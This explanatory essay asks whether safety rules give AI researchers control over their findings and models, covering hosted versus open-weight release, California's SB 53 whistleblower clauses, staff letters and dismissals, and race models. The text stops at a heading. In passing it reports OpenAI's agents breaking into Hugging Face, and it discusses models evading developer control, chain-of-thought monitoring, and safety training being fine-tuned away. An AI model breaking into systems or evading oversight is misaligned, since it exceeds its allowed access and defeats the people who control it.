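# Can safety regulation give AI researchers control over their findings and the systems they build?

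## What control over research and AI systems means

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) produces both knowledge about how to build capable computer systems and the systems themselves. For much of the field's history, universities, companies and independent researchers shared nearly everything, publishing papers in conference proceedings and posting code and finished models on public websites. Worry about misuse and accidents has since led companies, conferences and governments to make rules about what researchers may study, what they may publish and who may use the result. Safety regulation in this broad sense includes company policy as well as law.

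A researcher is a person who does AI research, whether in a company, in a university or alone. A developer is the organisation that trains a model and usually owns it. Rules that give the developer more control may not help the researcher, so it matters who controls what, and when.

### Findings, models and systems

A finding, such as a training method, an experimental result or a weakness in a piece of software, is knowledge, and anyone who understands it has it. A model is an object made of numbers. Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units joined by connections, and the weights are the numbers that record how strong each connection is. During training, the network works through a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of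 thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples (radiological images, say), needs much less computing power. Anyone who has the weights can do it, including someone who wants to undo the developer's safety training.

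A system is one or more models together with the software around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content.

One project often yields both a finding and a model, and a developer may be able to control one but not the other. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper about its language model GPT-3 but kept the model on its own servers. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane concludes that OpenAI had fine-grained control over the model and none over the ideas behind it. The most important idea was that a much bigger network, with more data and computing power, showed striking new abilities. Connor Leahy, who criticized the decision to publish, compared this with the saying that the only secret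 of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Several Chinese groups went on to build similar models.

Developers share models in two main ways. Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and people send it requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. In an open-weight release, anyone may download the weights. Definitions of open-weight release vary a little. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) requires the weights, a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it, while *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) requires only that the weights be widely available. Control depends on the weights, because a developer that releases them gives up its exclusive say over what people do with the model. "Open source" properly also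 requires training data, code and a permissive licence, and most models called open source don't meet that standard.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) explains the difference between hosted access and downloads by pointing out that a model is both information and a tool. Hosted access lets people use the tool in certain ways but withholds the information they would need to copy it, while a download gives them both. Information is hard to govern because the giver cannot take it back and the recipient can easily pass it on.

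This problem is milder in most sciences. A biologist can publish a photograph of a new beetle without giving readers the beetle itself. AI researchers build what they study, and Shevlane observes that the best description of a model is the model itself. A researcher who shares a model so that others can check the results therefore also gives them a working system, which costs almost nothing to copy, however much it cost to train. A paper on a dangerous virus also carries risks, but using it takes a laboratory and skill, while running a downloaded model takes a computer, though a large one for the biggest models. Shevlane describes AI systems as having left the laboratory with "diplomatic immunity", meaning that the field treated them first as scientific knowledge and only later, if at all, as possible hazards.

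### Four powers and when they run out

Control over a piece of research consists of the powers to refuse to do the work, withhold the result, set conditions on its use, and recall it after release. These powers are not all available at the same time, and some never apply to a finding.

In a hypothetical case, six researchers at an AI developer have an idea for a training method that would make models much better at finding security holes in software. The developer plans to use the method to train a model, Kestrel, and may then host Kestrel or release its weights. The table shows which powers over the method and the model remain at each stage, regardless of who holds them.

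| Stage | The method | Kestrel, hosted | Kestrel, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Before publication | Withhold; set conditions | Withhold; set conditions; recall | Withhold; set conditions; recall |
| At release | None over readers, unless a patent applies | Withhold the weights; set conditions | Set conditions, by licence only |
| After release | None over readers, unless a patent applies | Change the conditions; recall | Licence terms only; no recall |

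Researchers can first exercise control by refusing to start the work, which works equally well for the method and the model because neither exists yet. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest assessing risk at this point, as review boards do for research on human subjects, so that researchers can drop a dangerous line of work or watch it more closely. They concede that this is difficult because much AI research aims at very general abilities, and nobody can say with confidence at the outset what people will do with them. The six can still refuse the next task later on, but by then they know the method and the company has it on file.

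Withholding is most effective before publication, and it can be partial. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide the choice into what to release, when, and to whom. The developer could announce that the method works without explaining how to reproduce it. It could wait until software makers have fixed the vulnerabilities Kestrel found, or show the full paper only to security teams that sign an agreement. If it has let an outside tester try Kestrel on its servers, it can end the test, but it can't make the tester, or a departing employee, forget the method.

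Shevlane writes that, under the conventions of AI conferences, nobody owns the knowledge in a paper. Once researchers publish a method, they can demand a citation but cannot stop anyone from using it. A patent can sometimes give them more control, although AI researchers seldom seek one.

The developer's control over Kestrel depends on how it releases the model. If it hosts the model, it can approve users one by one, forbid certain uses, monitor for breaches and tighten the terms when something unexpected happens. OpenAI discovered misuse of GPT-3 this way, when users of a storytelling application produced sexual stories involving children, which the company had not foreseen. If the developer releases the weights, its conditions exist only in the licence, and it can no longer recall the model.

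### Three possible holders

The researcher, the developer and the state can each hold these powers, and writing on AI governance often treats the first two as one. In a thesis section on "the agency of researchers", Shevlane argues that open release leaves researchers with few means of steering what happens to their work, and that hosting supplies the means. The argument is persuasive, but the "powerful toolbox" it describes is for "the research lab", meaning the developer. A researcher employed by that developer may have no more say than before, and perhaps less. One of Shevlane's interviewees imagined a company telling a researcher, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do".

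States can direct researchers or the organisations that develop AI, and their instruments differ in which of the two they cover. The *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), from UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, urges governments to adopt common standards for science. LSE's *The UNESCO Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers will transform working conditions* (2020) says these standards cover scientists' autonomy, freedoms, responsibility and minimum working conditions, in private companies as well as public institutions. The Recommendation thus treats researchers as having a claim to control over their work. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) instead refers to "frontier developers" taking due care. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal library, a "frontier model" is one trained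 with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one whose yearly revenues, including those of its affiliates, exceed $500 million. These definitions depend on an organisation's resources, not on a person's scientific role in the project.

### Two senses of controlling a system

To control a system can mean to decide who uses it and for what. It can also mean to make the system behave as intended, and a good deal of the literature has this second sense in mind when it speaks of "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, according to *Meaningful human control* (2021), and its users disagree about what makes control meaningful. One influential answer, from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, sets two conditions:

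- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- Tracing: at least one person who designs or works with the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the two conditions to AI agents, systems that pursue goals by using software tools with little supervision. An agent can track the latest instruction exactly and still defeat the purpose behind it. In the extreme case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

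Developers can control access to a system without controlling its behaviour, or the reverse. A developer may vet every user of a hosted model and still find that the model does things nobody asked for. Researchers may also train an exceptionally well-behaved model, release the weights, and see a stranger fine-tune the good behaviour away. Shevlane argues that safe design loses much of its value if developers then share the system in a form that lets people get round the safety features.

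### When control is meaningful

Researchers have meaningful control over a finding or a system if their control changes what happens, lasts long enough to matter, and is held by them rather than by someone acting in their name. This test also applies to a method, a paper or a clause in an employment contract, whereas tracking and tracing concern the relation between people and a machine.

Sceptics usually question the first condition. If the motive to build something is strong enough, another group may build and release it anyway. Whittlestone and Ovadya list this doubt as one of the main sources of disagreement about restricted publication. The same doubt arises inside a company. A researcher who declines to work on Kestrel keeps a clear conscience, which is worth something, but if the developer gives the job to a colleague the next day, Kestrel is still built on schedule.

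Control that is certain to lapse can still be enough if it lasts long enough for its purpose. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that a delay can make a real difference if it lets others build defences, as is common in computer security. Three months of secrecy about the Kestrel method would be ample if software makers could repair the holes in two months, but close to useless if repairs took a year.

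The third condition is harder to check from outside, because a company or a ministry can always say its decision is what responsible scientists want. A fair test is whether the researchers could have decided otherwise and had that decision carried out. If the developer consults the six about releasing Kestrel and then does what it had already planned, they did not control the release.

None of this settles who should have the final say. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that small companies should not be deciding what people may do with the technology, and that OpenAI did so only because decent regulation was lacking. Shevlane argues that hosted access makes democratic oversight easier because it gives regulators an identifiable party to deal with and a point at which to enforce their rules. A rule based on that argument might prevent a great deal of harm, and so be a good rule, but still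 fail the test because it left researchers with no control.

Three kinds of rules can affect the four powers. Rules on research practice, including ethics review and any right to decline an assignment, govern which projects go ahead and how people carry them out. Some disclosure rules forbid or delay publication, while others require it. For example, California's law requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt written governance frameworks and report safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Deployment rules determine who may use a model, with what safeguards, and whether anyone can order its withdrawal.

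## What researchers can decide, refuse or report inside a company

Most people who build leading AI models are employees, and their contracts leave the employer nearly all the power to withhold a result, set conditions on it or recall it. They can refuse to do the work, though they may lose their jobs. Whistleblower laws add a narrow right to tell certain people about certain dangers. Any other influence researchers have depends on how much their employer wants to keep them.

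### Who owns the work

A researcher who joins a Californian developer typically signs an agreement to assign inventions to the company and keep its secrets. Employers don't need an agreement to own the copyright in code and papers that employees write as part of their jobs, because US law treats the employer as the author. But an invention belongs at first to the person who made it, so employers ask for the assignment in advance. California's Labor Code stops them from claiming what an employee invents entirely on her own time and without the company's equipment or secrets, unless the invention relates to the company's business or planned research. For someone who works on AI at an AI company, that exception covers most of the ideas she is likely to have at home.

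Trade secret law matters more than patents for most AI findings. A training method is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If one of the six researchers in the Kestrel example moves to a rival, she may use her general skills there but may not hand over the method. She is free to move because California refuses to enforce nearly all noncompete agreements, and that freedom gives her much of her bargaining power.

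Universities usually claim patentable inventions too, and share the royalties with the inventors, but they leave authors the copyright in their scholarly papers. More importantly, they don't normally decide what their staff publish, although a company that pays for the research may negotiate a right to see the paper first. A professor who discovered the Kestrel method could publish it, withhold it for a year, or show it only to people who repair software. But she could not train Kestrel if it costs as much as leading models do. University researchers therefore have the most say over findings but little over the largest models, because they seldom get to build them.

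### Who decides what to publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and said an author had to persuade several colleagues before a paper could be published. They also said the lab was reluctant to publish work that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

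Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that companies releasing AI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

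An embargo adopted for commercial reasons can still keep a dangerous method from people outside the company for six months. But the same reviewers can hold back a paper because it is hazardous or because it is embarrassing, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. If a safety rule told developers to withhold dangerous findings, these reviewers would probably apply it, which would strengthen the developer's power to withhold without helping the author. An author can't insist on secrecy either. If the six think their method is too dangerous to use, they can't keep it from the colleagues who will train Kestrel.

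Companies can also restrict what researchers say after they leave. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, because it protects people who report illegal activity, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

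### California's whistleblower clauses

California addressed part of that complaint in September 2025, when the governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code already protected employees in any industry who reported what they reasonably believed to be a breach of the law. SB 53 extends this protection by creating new duties for developers, which gives employees more breaches to report, and by letting some employees report a danger that breaks no law.

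**Who may report.** Any employee may report a breach of SB 53 to a government agency or to a superior. Only a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", may report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a clause-by-clause analysis by a legal research institute, finds this definition unclear. The theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading covers everyone who works on information security, while a narrow reading covers only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risk. A court may have to choose between them. Contractors have no protection under either reading, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

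**What they may report.** The danger must be specific and substantial, and must arise from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
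- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects to almost every part of this definition. A risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, whereas New York protects an employee who reports a serious danger to one person. Hundreds of deaths might not count if they happened separately. The risks are also new and uncertain, so an employee may keep quiet because she can't tell whether the danger she sees is big enough. However, she needs only "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger, so she is still protected if she turns out to be wrong.

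**Who they can tell.** A covered employee can report a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not use a contract or company policy to prevent this. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may leave out members of Congress. The list does not include the public, the press or independent safety organisations.

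Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The person who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. LawAI values the quarterly review because it gives the board an accurate picture of employees' concerns and a way to oversee the channel. It is less confident that employees will stay anonymous, because nothing expressly forbids the company from trying to identify who wrote a report, and the author is easier to identify if only a few people may use the channel.

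**What happens after retaliation.** An employee who sues must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a heavy burden, and the developer holds the records. A court can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the court may order the developer to pay her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is much weaker. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53.

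### A model over the threshold

Suppose Kestrel's developer is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply. It has published a safety framework that describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the framework, the developer promises not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself until outside testers have approved the safeguards. A safety researcher runs the tests and concludes that Kestrel can break into such networks by itself. Her managers interpret the results differently and set a release date.

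Kestrel's ability breaks no law, but SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The company would therefore violate SB 53 if it released Kestrel without the approval it had promised. She would have a specific violation to report, but the company writes the framework and can change it. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Her managers could therefore raise the threshold before the release, and she could no longer claim that the company had broken its promise, though it would still be liable for any materially false statements about the risk.

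She may also report the danger itself, without relying on the broken promise, if she has reasonable cause to think it meets the definition. Assessing such risks is her job, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. She can report before the release, because the definition covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. If she thinks Kestrel might attack a power grid with nobody directing it, she can report that as a catastrophic risk. A colleague who expects criminals to direct Kestrel's attacks on hospitals probably cannot, however many patients might die, because people would be in charge of the attack.

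She might first report to her manager's manager or use the anonymous channel. The channel would get her report to the directors within three months, which may be too late if Kestrel is released in three weeks. She can also go to the Attorney General without reporting to the company first. Federal trade secret law protects her if she shares secrets in confidence with an official or her own lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law.

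LawAI finds no explicit protection for public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. If a researcher posts test results online, gives them to a reporter, or sends them to an outside safety group without permission, the company can dismiss her and sue her for breach of confidence, and SB 53 gives her no clear defence.

Whether she may refuse to work on the release depends on whether she is right that it would break the law. Section 1102.5 also forbids retaliation against an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would result in a breach of state or federal law, and failing to follow the framework is such a breach. But a reasonable belief, which is enough to protect a report, may not be enough to protect a refusal, so she could lose protection if a court later agrees with her managers about the test results. The section does not protect a researcher who objects to legal work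 on grounds of conscience.

The researcher can't stop the release. She has a protected way to warn people, but most of them can't do much about it quickly. The injunctions she can seek under SB 53 concern retaliation, so she might keep her job, but Kestrel would still be released as planned. Only the Attorney General can sue over the framework, and the maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. LawAI concludes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if there is danger but no breach. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the company's own incident reports but has no clear power to make the company change course.

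### Europe and Congress

A colleague in the developer's Paris office would be better protected in some respects. The EU's AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also covers family members, whom LawAI thinks worth protecting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. People who go public are protected if they reported to the authorities and saw no appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

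The directive protects the colleague only if the report concerns a breach, because it has no equivalent of California's clause on dangers that break no law. This limit matters less because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignored a serious danger could well be in breach of the Act.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the US Senate that May, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the sponsors introduced it because restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI workers from going to the federal government.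 In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

The bill would go further than California's law. It would cover independent contractors and former employees, and protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial danger, without setting a minimum number of deaths. According to an unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker would complain to the Department of Labor and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. She could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive her rights. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that the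 bill might still leave unprotected evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees who report breaches of state AI law.

Another federal bill might weaken the protection Californians already have for reporting. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would set national safety rules for the largest models and bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many of the reports that SB 53 protects concern breaches of those duties. Without the duties, any employee's right to report a breach of them would be of little use, although covered employees might keep the right to report catastrophic risks. This may not happen, because one of the sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an explanation of the bill in November under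 which more protective state laws would survive.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats are keen to investigate AI companies but haven't yet agreed on how to organise the work. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again. States won't necessarily act if Congress doesn't. In 2026, a Utah bill that would have let whistleblowers sue passed a state House committee unanimously, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it unfixable.

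### Letters, refusals and resignations

Researchers were putting pressure on their employers long before legislatures took up the issue. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's software to help analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Although no law required it to do either, Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

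The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the staff controlled only Google's part in it. The pledge they had won was a company policy, which Google remained free to change. Google removed the ban on weapons work from its principles in February 2025 and made a new deal with the Pentagon in April 2026.

By 2026 the most sought-after researchers had more bargaining power. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a small elite. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best people. A developer that annoys these researchers may soon lose them to a competitor. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one summer month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in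 chemistry, to Anthropic.

Curi gives examples of what this leverage has achieved. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California, which it backed very late. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

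It's hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology, and her sources also cite public hostility to AI and a series of safety incidents as causes. A company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to help write it. The sources who credit the researchers include the researchers themselves and officials who would like somebody to blame. Brockman's donation is the best example of the researchers' influence, because they had attacked that group by name.

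Letters have also drawn more signers. The "right to warn" letter of 2024 had 13, while "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter that asked the US government to pace AI development, had more than 1,000. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signers including herself and guessed that they made up 8–10% of everyone employed at the leading developers. The letter alone did not slow development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that the technology might wipe out humanity, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then backed pacing. Their companies are racing each other, and neither man had to give employees a say in the pace of development.

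### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI showed the limits of dissent at the start of October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers: Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal article.

Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, which people can read to monitor them. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper that argued for preserving this ability. In the summer of 2026 they were worried about new designs that reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni helped to draft a proposal that developers should agree not to pursue such designs, and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. He says this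 version contained no company secrets and that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt. Korbak was working with METR, an independent evaluator of AI risks, to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

On 1 September a news site published design details of OpenAI's new model, and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

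They also say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that, by their accounts, OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, Balesni that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had opened an executive's email, which she says she did by mistake and reported within minutes. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it added that their public letter did not disclose the full breach, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models.

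Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. A developer has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks about the design of its models, and disappearing messages make an inquiry difficult. OpenAI had also tolerated blunt public criticism. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so (The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). But OpenAI has not described the additional breach, and the three say it gave them nothing in writing. Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people for dissent would have every reason to deny it, so the denial can't reassure the colleagues who remain. Korbak says some of them are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

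SB 53 addresses this sort of uncertainty by making the developer prove its reasons in court, but only if the employee made a protected report. A warning to a manager about a catastrophic risk could qualify, but a conversation with METR or Redwood would not, even when talking to them is part of the job, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would help more people than a lawsuit. Anthropic has partly done this through an agreement that gives METR's staff "employee-like access". The company tells employees to share information with them but excludes, among other things, the architecture of its models, which is the main subject of OpenAI's leak inquiry.

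### Pressure and law compared

The main argument for relying on staff pressure is that it can work faster than legislation. OpenAI retreated over Kokotajlo's equity more than a year before California had a law that might have helped him, while the federal whistleblower bill made no progress in its first 18 months. Researchers can also press their employer over matters that no statute covers, such as a donation, a lobbying position or a contract with the armed forces. They can do so before any harm occurs, without having to show that anyone has broken the law or that more than 50 people might die.

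One objection is that researchers' influence depends on the labour market. Companies listen to researchers who are hard to replace, and most employees are easier to replace than Shazeer and Jumper. If training comes to depend more on money and chips than on talent, or if models take over more of the research, the same letter with the same signatures will put little pressure on companies. Even in the tight labour market of 2026, three well-known researchers lost their jobs within weeks of speaking out, though that may not have been the reason. The market may have made dismissal easier to bear, since people with their skills can find other work. But a researcher who leaves loses any say over the model she was worried about, and if she joins a rival, she helps build another one.

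The objection seems right about how long the leverage will last, but it doesn't show that the leverage is weak now. So far, pressure has changed developers' policies more than whistleblower law has, and the law's main advantage is that it would outlast a slump in hiring. The law would be more useful if it covered contractors and outside evaluators and protected people who go public as a last resort. In November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI came to fear that some unreleased models were too unsafe ever to release, and the public learned of this from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). California's law still offers no clear protection to employees who talk to reporters.

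## Limits on the research itself

Employees who fear their companies' unreleased models can't stop the work, and company leaders often reply that they can't either, because a competitor would carry on. If that is true, a rule binding every developer could restore the choice to stop. This is the strongest argument that regulation can add to researchers' control over their work, specifically their power to refuse it.

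### The argument from competition

Suppose Kestrel's developer and a rival must each decide whether to train a far more capable model before anyone knows how to monitor it. Each cell of the table shows the two companies' scores for one outcome, with Kestrel's developer first. The scores account for danger as well as profit.

| | Rival holds back | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel's developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
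| Kestrel's developer proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Kestrel's developer and its rival face a prisoner's dilemma. Kestrel's developer gains a point by proceeding, whatever the rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival proceeds. The rival reasons the same way, so both proceed and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

Now suppose a law deducts 2 points from any developer that proceeds. If the other developer holds back, proceeding scores 2 and holding back scores 3. If the other proceeds, the scores are −1 and 0. Holding back is now better in both cases, so both developers hold back and score 3 each, without a penalty.

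The penalty works only if its average, counting offenders who escape it, is greater than the one-point gain. If the regulator catches half of all offenders, a penalty of 2 averages 1 per offender, which only cancels the gain.

The result is much worse if the law doesn't reach the rival, perhaps because it is in another country. The rival proceeds because that scores higher whether Kestrel's developer holds back (4 rather than 3) or proceeds (1 rather than 0). Kestrel's developer still obeys, because disobeying would score −1, but it now scores 0 instead of the 1 it would have scored with no law. It therefore has good reason to lobby against the law or move abroad, and the rival builds the dangerous model anyway. A partial rule can still be worth having if the outsider is a long way behind, because it delays the dangerous model by roughly the time the outsider needs to catch up.

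*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, teams can cut safety to improve their chance of winning, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that it avoids disaster. If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader adopts only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader that is 0.3 ahead on the model's scale settles for a 30% chance of avoiding disaster if the losers would get nothing from its success. If they would get half the winner's benefit, they are less eager to overtake it, and the chance rises to 60%.

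People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's last move into account when choosing between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. A game is poor evidence of how company boards make decisions, but the copying of an opponent's moves suggests that developers might hold back more readily if they could see others doing so.

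In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute a matrix with the same ordering as the table, which they attribute to people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence. They argue that advocates overrate the benefits of racing, and that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose proceeding alone is therefore worth only 2. A developer that expects its rival to hold back would then hold back too, since 3 is more than 2, and would proceed only if it expected the rival to proceed. The two companies would need reliable information about each other more than they would need a penalty.

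A rule can also stop work that should go ahead. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe developers give up some of their payoff and move more slowly. It finds that private and public interests conflict only for some combinations of risk and timing. In some long races, society does better if developers take more risks.

The players in all these models are developers, but a legal limit would also help individual researchers. If the law forbade training AI models that can't be monitored, California's protection for employees who refuse to break the law would cover a researcher who refused to help train one.

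### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous research can go ahead even if nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take a far-reaching step alone. Each judges whether the step would do more good than harm, and sometimes misjudges. Because one favourable judgement is enough, the most optimistic agent decides for everybody, and the step happens more often than it should, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

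Suppose n groups independently discover the Kestrel method, and publishing it would be a mistake. If each group publishes with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For ten groups, each with a 5% chance of publishing, that is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone on their own judgement. If publication required two of the ten groups to favour it, the chance of publishing by mistake would fall from 40% to about 9%, and if it required three, to about 1%. A rule that let any single group veto publication could wrongly block it. If each of the ten groups wrongly objected 5% of the time, they would block publication in 40% of the cases where it was right to publish.

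The 40% figure is probably too high for AI. Leading developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent. If they all made exactly the same errors, the figure would be 5%. Groups can also correct for the curse themselves. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may well have paid too much because every other bidder valued the item less. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding lower. Likewise, a group that knows nine others found the method and kept quiet should ask what they noticed. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people often mistake the curse for a flaw that affects every kind of agent. But developers keep their research secret, so a group may never learn that nine others held back.

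The historical record is a harder problem for the principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede past experience does not clearly support the principle. The best-known case of scientists agreeing to hold back is almost as ambiguous.

### Recombinant DNA

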